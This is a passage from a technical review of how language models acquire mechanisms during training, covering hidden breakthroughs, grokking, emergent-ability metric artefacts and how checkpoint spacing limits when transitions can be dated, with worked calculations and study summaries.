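Parley calculated the loss that a model should reach with each amount of grammatical knowledge. There are v = 8 symbols at each level, and the grammar allows a fraction f = 1/4 of possible combinations. A model that uses only the two preceding tokens and can't tell how they were produced should have a loss of about

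ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 ≈ 1.21

If it can tell, the second term disappears and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

The test loss had plateaus close to the predicted values. To move to each lower plateau, the model should need one more hidden symbol. In the 27-token test sentences, these were:

| Stage | Checkpoint examined | Hidden symbol newly needed |
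|---|---|---|
| 1a | Step 1,024 | None |
| 1b | Step 16,384 | The one behind tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | Step 262,144 | The one behind tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | Step 2,097,152 | The one behind tokens 1–9 |

Parley tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a hidden symbol from the model's internal vectors. At each stage, the probes could identify the symbol that the theory required. In models with six or twelve layers, they could identify the symbol behind the first nine tokens from around the middle layer. Later layers gradually improved the prediction of the last token, much as an outside pass would.

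The theory identified which hidden symbols to look for, so Parley had to probe for only three of the 13 in a test sentence. All three appeared at the predicted stage, which is a better record than one successful search. But the method depends on knowing the grammar that generated the data, and nobody has a comparable description of ordinary text.

The probes show that a layer contains information about a symbol, but not which heads compute it or whether the model uses it. With only one checkpoint per stage, they also can't show whether a symbol became readable before or after the loss fell. Probing only the finished model would probably have found the same symbols, but it wouldn't have linked each one to a particular improvement.

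### Searching without stages

Researchers could test whether using stages saves work by giving a stage-guided search and an unguided one the same compute and comparing how many mechanisms each finds. None of these studies reports such a test.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) shows how much a search can find without stages. Gordon, Baker and colleagues used only the trained Pythia-14M to compute susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, then grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities. This gave 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that start a sentence, exponents in mathematical expressions and brackets after the name of a function. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's internal vectors into many rarely active parts. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

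These clusters are groups of tokens that the model treats alike, and finding the mechanism behind each one would take further work. Much the same is true of the spacing fin. Susceptibilities from a single checkpoint can reveal this kind of structure, so finding the fin may have depended more on the measurement than on the stages.

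## Transitions that averages hide and transitions that metrics create

Researchers often look for transitions in curves that summarize a model's performance, such as average loss or test accuracy. These curves can stay smooth while the model suddenly learns something, causing researchers to skip the period in which a mechanism formed. They can also jump when the model has only improved steadily, leading researchers to search a period in which nothing special happened.

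### How sudden changes add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a model learns 100 skills, one every 200 steps, and each lowers the average loss by 0.02 nats. Learning a skill takes some time, so the loss that remains because of skill k follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

remaining loss from skill k at step t = 0.02 / (1 + exp((t − 200k) / 100))

Each skill's loss curve falls from 90% to 10% of its starting height in about 440 steps, or 2% of a 20,000-step run, and would look like a clear transition on its own. But except at the beginning and end of the run, the total loss falls by almost exactly 0.0001 nats per step. That rate varies by only 0.2% either way, which is too little to notice in a real loss curve. Even when one skill is improving fastest, it accounts for only half of the fall in the total, because neighbouring skills are improving too.

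The steps in the loss curve reappear if the skills are learned further apart. With 20 skills, one every 1,000 training steps, the total loss falls about 19 times as fast in the middle of a transition as it does between two transitions. So a skill produces a visible drop only if it affects the loss unusually strongly or the model learns it while learning unusually little else. Induction heads probably left a visible bump in Olsson and colleagues' loss curves because they help predict so many tokens.

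Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that much of what language models learn may be like this. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful much more often than others. If the k-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the n most common ones has a loss of

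L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^(−α)

where L_∞ is the loss once it has learned them all. This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve that researchers usually see when they train larger models or train for longer. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, then with α = 0.4 the hundredth skill takes about 630 times as long as the first.

In one artificial task, each input contains 100 random bits and a marker that selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd. The network's loss on each subtask dropped suddenly after a plateau, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

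Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens of real text. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several skills. They also call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest assumption, and accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Since they had only one model of each size, some of the sharp drops could be noise.

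Even if the skills are discrete, the quanta model isn't a reliable guide to when they form. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills but reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps.

### Recovering hidden breakthroughs with POLCA

An obvious remedy is to plot the loss on each example separately and group the examples whose curves look alike. This can fail if one example needs several skills that the model learns at different times, or if two different skills appear together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore also split each example's loss by the direction in which the parameters move. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), has three steps:

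1. Choose directions. At intervals during training, find the direction in parameter space in which the average loss has the most curvature, leaving out directions already chosen. At the end, discard any direction along which the average loss rose over training, since it probably reflects oscillation and not learning.
2. Assign each example's change in loss to these directions. Between two checkpoints, the change along a direction is approximately the gradient of the example's loss along it, multiplied by how far the parameters moved along it. If the gradient is 0.5 and the parameters move by −0.02, the direction accounts for a fall of 0.01. A small correction allows for curvature. Adding up these changes gives one curve for each example and direction.
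3. For each direction, cluster the examples by the shape of their curves.

The first test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters that learns to add three-digit numbers. It tracked the model's loss on 5,000 output digits, at checkpoints no more than 20 steps apart. The model has to learn each digit position and how to carry a one from the column to the right.

Clustering the plain loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but not carrying. With random digits, a one is carried into the tens column 45% of the time and into the hundreds column 49.5% of the time, so a cluster in which 51% of the tokens involve a carry is hardly better than chance. POLCA produced a cluster with 97% carries, which contained 74% of the relevant carry tokens:

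| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss assigned to individual parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

POLCA had more chances to produce a pure cluster because it clusters the examples again for every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues also needed to know about carrying to pick out the best cluster. A researcher without that knowledge might still have noticed the carries, since they made up 90% of a cluster along the second of the 50 directions.

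The last column counts clusters whose curves bend upward most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. This rule is generous because every curve has a sharpest bend and the rule sets no minimum size. In a falling curve, an upward bend also comes at the end of a drop, so a drop that began before step 1,000 may count as hidden. But random directions gave far fewer late bends under the same rule, which suggests that the high-curvature directions pick up something real.

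The second test used a three-layer model with about 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded 4 of 30 directions, and 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and its loss moved in the opposite direction from the loss of a cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Some of these curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Clusters of the ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

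The evidence from the Wikipedia model is weaker than the arithmetic result, because nobody has a list of the skills the model learned. The labels came from automatic part-of-speech tags, which the team refined by hand after looking at the examples nearest each cluster's centre. That procedure favours simple grammatical patterns and probably misses other skills.

POLCA narrows down which examples and periods to study, but it doesn't identify a circuit. A direction in parameter space can involve every weight, and the team did not trace any direction to particular heads or MLP blocks. They also warn that one direction may mix several concepts. POLCA would be difficult to apply to larger models because finding high-curvature directions takes a lot of compute and computing the curves requires frequent checkpoints. The random directions in the table avoid the curvature computation and still recover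 carrying fairly well, but they miss most of the late breakthroughs.

### A circuit that forms while the loss is flat

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, researchers could measure a hidden circuit as it grew. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs.

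They worked out how the finished network does this. It represents the two inputs a and b as sines and cosines at a few frequencies, then combines them so that the score for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of the terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

When a = 50, b = 80 and c = 17, all five cosines equal 1, so with equal weights they add up to 5. For the wrong answer 18, they add up to about −2.

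The team could measure the circuit at earlier checkpoints because they knew the five frequencies. Their restricted loss is computed with only these frequencies kept in the network's output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task. Their excluded loss is computed on the training data with only these frequencies removed, so it rises as the network starts to rely on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

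| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorises the training data |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises | The circuit forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | The memorised solution disappears |

For 8,000 epochs, the new circuit had no visible effect on the training loss or the test loss. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. Comparing the network just before and just after that improvement would mainly show memorisation disappearing. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases, with some overlap, in networks that learn group operations other than modular addition.

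Researchers can't use these measures to find an unknown circuit, however, because computing them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would happen. They also measured the sum of the squared weights, which can be computed without knowing the circuit, and it kept falling while the circuit was forming. A researcher could have used it to see that the network was still changing, but not to identify the circuit that was forming.

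### How a pass-or-fail score creates a jump

Suppose that a model must produce a ten-token answer and gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p¹⁰. The table follows a model whose p rises steadily from one checkpoint to the next:

| Checkpoint | p | Loss per token | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
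| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 90.4% |

Accuracy rises by half a percentage point between the first two checkpoints and by 56 points between the last two. A small test makes the jump look sharper. With 100 questions, the model at checkpoint 1 would have about a 91% chance of getting none right and would appear to lack the ability altogether. A researcher who looked for a new mechanism between checkpoints 5 and 6 would be too late, because 86% of the fall in loss had happened by checkpoint 5.

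*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument to challenge reports of sudden abilities in larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had defined these as abilities that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted, with performance near chance up to some model size and well above chance beyond it. The dispute is mostly about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training time.

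Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on arithmetic. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With a larger test set, even the smaller models had above-chance accuracy. In BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities came from two all-or-nothing scores: whether the output exactly matched the answer, and whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable score. They concluded that some reported examples of sudden abilities appear to come from the analysis, but did not claim that such abilities are impossible.

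The choice of replacement metric also matters, because a smooth curve is little use if it measures something other than the ability in question. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises the count of token changes because, on a word-unscrambling task, it correlates only weakly with getting the word right.

### Jumps in continuous measures

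Several researchers have replied that some sudden changes still appear with a continuous score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the models scored near chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The probability they gave to the correct option, which is a continuous score, followed the same pattern.

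The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, had begun to improve earlier. Du and colleagues point out that such an improvement needn't mean a model is getting better at the task. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option has an expected Brier score of 1.5. If it gives every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the answer. So they have good grounds for discounting the early improvement. But they also describe performance as climbing gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, which is evidence for a threshold at which learning begins rather than for a sudden jump.

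In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case by training 200 small transformers of each size on addition, each with a different random seed. They tested the models on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

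Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds and training it further. With 10% MMLU questions in the training data, some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others didn't, and their losses on MMLU also formed separate groups. They conclude that an individual model can either have or lack a skill, while the chance of acquiring it rises gradually with size. The results support the idea that some skills are discrete, but they compare finished models, so they don't show how quickly any one model learned.

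*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But if models acquire a skill at different sizes, pooling thousands of them could smooth out the jumps, just as averaging over skills does.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random seeds, and analysed the text it generated at each checkpoint. Although the loss curves stayed smooth, around epochs 230–250 the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and correct words began to appear at more regular intervals.

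Hong and Hong argue that several continuous measures changing together can't be an artefact of scoring. But all of these measures come from the same generated text, with each word marked correct or incorrect by whether it appears in the training vocabulary. The model also generated text by always choosing the most probable character. Suppose that after "y" it gives "o" a probability of 0.49 and some other letter 0.51. If these probabilities swap, the model goes from never writing "o" there to always writing it, while the loss on "o" falls by only 0.04. So these thresholds could have produced much of the jump. Plotting the probability of each letter in words such as "you" across checkpoints would be a better test.

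### Using summary curves in a search

A flat stretch of the loss curve is weak evidence that no mechanism formed if the curve would usually miss one. If there is a 50% chance that a mechanism formed in some period, and the curve would show one in ten such events, a flat curve lowers that chance only to 47%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one, but the addition and grokking experiments show that important changes can leave the average loss almost unchanged. Plateaus in an LLC curve are also weak evidence, because the LLC is another summary of the whole model. A flat curve alone is therefore not a good reason to exclude a period from a search.

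A jump in accuracy takes less work to check, because the check only requires running the model on the test questions. At checkpoints before and after the jump, a researcher can compute the log-probability of each correct answer, using more questions if accuracy is near zero. If the log-probability also jumps, that period is a good place to start looking for the mechanism. If it rises steadily, the jump in accuracy is a poor guide to when the mechanism formed. The steady rise could be an average of many sudden ones, so it is worth plotting individual examples before concluding that the model learned gradually.

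## What checkpoint spacing can miss

Researchers can compare a model before and after a jump only if somebody saved it at both points. They can run new measurements on old checkpoints at any time, but they can't measure the model between two checkpoints without repeating that part of training. Checkpoint spacing, the number of steps or tokens between consecutive checkpoints, therefore limits every method of dating structure described so far.

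### The chance of catching a transition

Suppose that checkpoints come every D steps, and that a transition lasts w steps and starts at a point unrelated to the schedule. The probability that at least one checkpoint falls inside the transition is

P = min(1, w/D)

If the transition lasts 300 steps and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the probability is 0.3.

When a lasting change happens entirely between two checkpoints, researchers can still detect it by comparing them, but they can't tell whether it took 5 steps or 900. A structure that forms and disappears between the two may leave no sign in either checkpoint.

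The same formula gives the probability of seeing which of two events came first. If they are d steps apart, a checkpoint falls between them with probability min(1, d/D). Otherwise both first appear at the same checkpoint, and the researcher can't use their order as evidence that one depends on the other.

A boundary rule based on slopes needs more than one checkpoint per stage. To recognise a plateau in an LLC curve, a researcher must estimate the slope at the plateau and on both sides of it. Five checkpoints per stage is a modest requirement, and for a stage of width w they can be at most w/5 apart.

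### Pythia's schedule and a small model's stages

The Pythia models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) have checkpoints at step numbers that double up to 512, then at every 1,000th step. Each step used 2,097,152 tokens, so the gap from step 512 to step 1,000 is about 1.02 billion tokens, and each later gap is about 2.1 billion. Other releases had far sparser checkpoints. By the paper's count, which uses the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family, GPT-Neo had 30, BLOOM had 8 and OPT had 2.

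Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints of their small language model, one every 10 steps, and did most of their analysis on every tenth checkpoint. Each step used 102,400 tokens, so the checkpoints they analysed are about 10 million tokens apart. The two stages in which the previous-token and induction heads formed together last 10,500 steps, or about 1.08 billion tokens. That is slightly longer than the gap between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, and about half as long as Pythia's later gaps.

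The table shows what would have happened if they had saved the small model after the same numbers of tokens as Pythia:

| Stage of the small model (steps) | Tokens seen | Checkpoints, one every 100 steps | Checkpoints on Pythia's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | 0–92 million | 9 | 7 |
| 900–6,500 | 92–666 million | 56 | 3 |
| 6,500–8,500 | 666–870 million | 20 | 0 |
| 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 billion | 85 | 1 |
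| 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.12 billion | 330 | 2 |

The LLC peaked at step 6,500 and reached a trough at step 8,500. On Pythia's schedule, both steps would fall between the checkpoints at 537 million and 1.07 billion tokens, so the drop that led Wang and colleagues to a new circuit would probably not have shown up. If the same stages had come later, where Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, the third stage would have had a 10% chance of containing a checkpoint, and the third and fourth together a 51% chance.

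### Why tokens don't convert between models

This comparison assumes that a stage takes the same number of tokens in both models, which is probably wrong. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues for the start of induction-head formation can also give the date in tokens:

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before induction heads form, but it raises the number of tokens by about 55%, because each step uses twice as many. So neither steps nor tokens carry over from one training setup to another.

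The formula predicts that induction heads form after about 820 million tokens in Pythia and about 145 million in the small model. For the small model, that is step 1,400, but its induction heads began to form only after step 8,500. Part of the error may come from the small model's vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the size used to fit the formula. Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect when induction heads form.

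If stages lengthen in proportion to the start times the formula predicts, the small model's third stage would last about 1.2 billion tokens in Pythia, and the table would overstate the problem. The formula predicts when the rise starts but not how long it lasts.

Timing can shift even when the training data are identical. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained four models with 31 million parameters from the same starting point on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three of the models differed only in the learning rate of the readout, the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into a score for each token. Raising this rate sixteenfold made the typical feature of the readout peak at step 32 instead of step 128.

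In the fourth model, He and colleagues halved the warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate increases. The peak stayed at the same checkpoint. But the checkpoints in that part of training were at steps 32, 64 and 128, so the peak could have moved considerably without reaching the next one. They therefore say only that it didn't change on their grid of checkpoints.

### Dates that come from the schedule

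In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. The match improves early in training and then often gets worse. They suspected the match peaks when specialised attention heads form.

They dated the formation of these heads by the first checkpoint at which a score passed a threshold. This date can be late by up to one checkpoint interval. In the Pythia models, it was step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint was step 512, so the score could have passed the threshold at any point between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. Earlier researchers had found that the match with reading times also peaked at 2 billion tokens, so at this spacing either event could have come first.

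To get better evidence, Aoyama and Wilcox needed models that went through the transition at other points in training. They left out BLOOM because its available checkpoints probably all come after the transition. They trained their own GPT-2 models, saving them at 500,000 tokens, 1 million, 2 million and so on up to 256 million, then every 500 million up to 10 billion. Changing the batch size moved the transition, and the peak moved with it in three of four collections of reading data. This is much stronger evidence than the coincidence in Pythia because it doesn't depend on which event came first between two checkpoints.

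Song, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. Their measure of how the model's internal vectors are arranged jumped between steps 256 and 512. The change took at most 0.2% of training, so it counts as a phase transition. No checkpoint was released between those steps, so it is unknown whether the change was abrupt or spread over all 256 steps (537 million tokens).

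Uneven spacing causes a different problem for automatic methods. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained an OPT model on 100 million words and tested it on the 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in BLiMP. They saved checkpoints at irregular steps, from 100, 350 and 1,250 up to 30,800, with more early in training, and measured how strongly the model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones at each checkpoint. They then used two change-point methods, which estimate where a series of numbers shifts.

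The first method, CUSUM, tries splitting the series after each checkpoint. It picks the split with the largest difference between the average before and the average after:

score of a split = |average after − average before|

The second method, from the ruptures software library, looks for segments that are as uniform as possible. The two methods often gave different dates. For sentences with causative verbs, CUSUM gave step 30,000 and ruptures gave step 8,200. For the nine categories in which the model preferred the wrong sentences early on and the right ones later, the average date was step 20,367 by CUSUM and step 6,994 by ruptures.

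The spacing may explain some of the late dates, because CUSUM gives every checkpoint the same weight however far apart they are. Suppose a measurement rises steadily, by 1 every 1,000 steps, and a researcher saves the model at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000, giving values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The score is 11.4 for a split after the first checkpoint and grows with each later split, reaching 25.8 for a split just before the last checkpoint. So the method reports a late change although nothing sudden happened. With evenly spaced checkpoints, every split would get the same score, and the date would depend on noise.

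The dates from ruptures are also coarse. Every category that the model ended up getting right is dated to one of five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750. Manna and colleagues can reasonably conclude that much of the grammar settled in this period, but they can't put most of the categories in order. Before trusting a date from irregular checkpoints, a researcher should at least run the method on a steady trend sampled at the same steps and see what date it gives.

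### Which open models have early checkpoints

Aoyama and colleagues judged that Pythia was the only available model family with checkpoints early enough to show induction heads forming. The original OLMo, another open model, has its first checkpoint at step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens. Releases from 2025 and 2026 have only partly improved on this.

*PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine training runs with new random seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters, for a total of about 7,000 new checkpoints. These runs are very useful for testing whether a stage recurs, but they follow Pythia's checkpoint schedule and so leave the same gaps. Ten runs would help fill a gap if the transition came at a different step in each. If each run had an independent 10% chance of saving a checkpoint during a transition, ten runs would have about a 65% chance of saving at least one. But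 when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their setups with three seeds each, induction heads formed at nearly the same time across seeds, so the extra Pythia runs probably all miss the same part of that transition.

The Allen Institute for AI retrained the start of one of its models and released the checkpoints as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. The release has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens, the same spacing as in most of Pythia's training. But it has none between step 0 and step 1,000, where Pythia has ten, so it suits research on changes that come after the first few billion tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for example, used it as the main source for dating when information becomes readable inside the model.

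OLMo 3, a newer family from the same institute, is worse for this purpose. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia models begin to prefer correct word forms by about 100 million tokens of training. The study couldn't look for the same onset in OLMo 3 because no checkpoints from that early have been released.

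Researchers also skip many of the checkpoints they have. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) analysed all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model but only 20 for each of the others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) chose models partly because they had relatively dense checkpoints, then took about 20 from each, roughly one every 20 billion tokens. At that spacing, there is about a 5% chance that a checkpoint falls within a transition as long as the small model's two induction stages.

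If a score rises once and stays high, a better way to save work is to test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that doesn't contain the rise, and repeat. This finds the rise among 5,000 checkpoints in 13 tests. It won't find temporary structure, and it doesn't suit an LLC curve, which can rise and fall several times.

### What dense saving costs

Saving every checkpoint is easy for a small model. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, all 5,000 checkpoints of Hoogland and colleagues' language model take about 34 gigabytes. One copy of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, so 5,000 copies would take 70 terabytes. Saving that model only at the 154 checkpoints in Pythia's schedule would take about 2.2 terabytes.

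These figures cover only the parameters. The Adam optimizer, which Biderman and colleagues used, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, and training can't resume exactly without them. At 32 bits each, they add 56 gigabytes to a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, and 5,000 complete copies would take 350 terabytes. A developer could save the averages with only a few checkpoints and restart training from those.

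Some questions can be answered by saving only part of the model at each checkpoint. He et al. tracked Pythia's readout from its weights alone, and the readout holds about 10% of the parameters in Pythia-1B. A developer studying only how the readout changes could save it about ten times as often in the same storage space. This doesn't help find an unknown mechanism, because nobody knows beforehand which part to save.

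### Spacing checkpoints by proportion

If early changes are faster than later ones, it makes sense to let the gaps grow. Suppose each checkpoint comes at r times the step of the one before. A transition from step a to step b then contains a checkpoint with probability

P = min(1, ln(b/a) / ln r)

For the small model's third stage, b/a is 8,500/6,500, or about 1.31. If the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next, the probability that a checkpoint falls within the stage is 39%. If it grows by 10% each time, the stage always contains two or three checkpoints.

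If each checkpoint came 10% later than the last, only about 110 would cover Pythia's 143,000 steps, and about seven of them would fall between steps 512 and 1,000. But by step 100,000 they would be 10,000 steps apart, ten times Pythia's spacing. Later training can matter too, since Biderman and colleagues report a change in the larger Pythia models after step 65,000. For their regression model, Hoogland and colleagues used both 100 checkpoints at even intervals and 90 at growing ones.

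Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, chose a schedule that changes gradually from one kind of spacing to the other. They trained five models with 124 million parameters for a million steps each. The gap after step t was approximately

gap = 100 + 0.0249t

so it grew from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. This gave 222 checkpoints per run, with about 50 in the first 10,000 steps. The same number spaced evenly would have put only two there after step 0.

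The models' predictions were most like plain token frequencies at around step 1,000. They later came closest to the statistics of token pairs, then of sequences of three, four and five tokens, in that order. Evenly spaced checkpoints would have missed the first of these peaks, because the first one after step 0 would have come at about step 4,500.

### Saving when something moves

A schedule fixed in advance wastes checkpoints on periods when little changes. Instead, a developer could save the model often but keep only the latest copies, deleting the oldest each time. When a statistic that takes little compute starts to change, the developer keeps all the recent copies and continues to save densely until it settles. The recent copies can capture the start of a transition, which the statistic can reveal only after it has begun. For a 7-billion-parameter model, storing 100 recent copies would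 take 1.4 terabytes, regardless of the length of the training run.

The hard part is choosing which statistic should trigger dense saving. The training loss would miss any hidden breakthrough, and a prefix-matching score detects only one kind of head. Weight movement is more general. In Pythia, the readout reorganised between about steps 512 and 1,600 according to He and colleagues' main measure, and very few checkpoints were saved in that window. Simpler measures of the readout's movement peaked slightly earlier, by step 256 or 512. A trigger based on movement could therefore have started dense saving in time, though this is a judgement made in hindsight about one matrix. None of these studies tried such a trigger during training, and in a large model some weights may always be moving enough to set it off.

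### Training a short interval again

If a developer learns only after training which gap between checkpoints is interesting, they can go back to the checkpoint before it and repeat that stretch of training, saving checkpoints more often. For Pythia, the 488 steps from 512 to 1,000 are 0.34% of the run. Saving every 10 steps would add 48 checkpoints, which would take about 670 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

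To restart a training run from a checkpoint, outsiders need the training code, the data in its original order and, ideally, the optimizer's running averages. Pythia comes with the code and tools that reproduce every batch. Biderman and colleagues used them to retrain the last 7% and 21% of some runs with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, so restarting partway through a run is practical.

A rerun won't match the original run exactly. The Allen Institute for AI started its rerun from the same step-0 parameters as the official model, but warns that the two differ because training on its hardware isn't deterministic. It suggests comparing them at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, where both have checkpoints. Researchers who rerun the training between two checkpoints can make the same comparison at the later one. If the same attention heads have the same functions in both versions, the rerun's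 closely spaced checkpoints are probably a good guide to what happened in the original run. If not, they still show a real example of the transition, but in a slightly different model from the one the researchers set out to explain. Restarting just before the transition gives small differences less time to grow than restarting from step 0.

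## Transitions in larger models during pretraining and fine-tuning

To save checkpoints densely around a transition, developers need to know roughly when it will happen. They could find out by training a small model first, if larger models go through the same transition after the same number of tokens. Tigges and colleagues examined whether this holds in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with the same batch size.

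### Small models as a timetable

The models were tested on four tasks, including the one about John and Mary. In another, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the third, it has to produce a verb that agrees with its subject, and in the fourth, the pronoun that usually goes with a name. Every model except the smallest ended up about equally good at these tasks, and most learned each one after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn any faster, and on the John-and-Mary task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

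The heads behind these abilities also formed at similar times. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while or just before the models improved on the John-and-Mary task. Tigges and colleagues did not search for circuits in the two largest models because of the compute required.

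A timetable like this could save a lot of work. The period from 2 to 8 billion tokens is 2% of Pythia's training and contains three checkpoints. A researcher could find this period by searching all 154 checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model, then search only those three checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. If compute is proportional to model size, the first search takes about as much compute as searching nine checkpoints of the larger model, so the total would be equivalent to searching about 12 of its checkpoints instead of all 154.

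Abilities will probably appear at different points in training in a model trained differently. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the models learn common skills at similar times because they all see the same data. Batch size also affects timing, as Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads shows. A small model also can't show when an ability appears if it never acquires that ability, and Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may follow different patterns.

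Knowing when an ability appeared may not lead to the right components in the finished model, as the name-copying head in Pythia-160M showed. To measure how much a circuit changed, the team compared its components at each checkpoint with those at earlier ones. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. Larger models generally had more stable circuits, but the pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training. Circuits also became more like the final one as training went on, though with many fluctuations. A circuit found just after an ability appears is therefore likely to be a worse guide to the finished model than one found at a later checkpoint.

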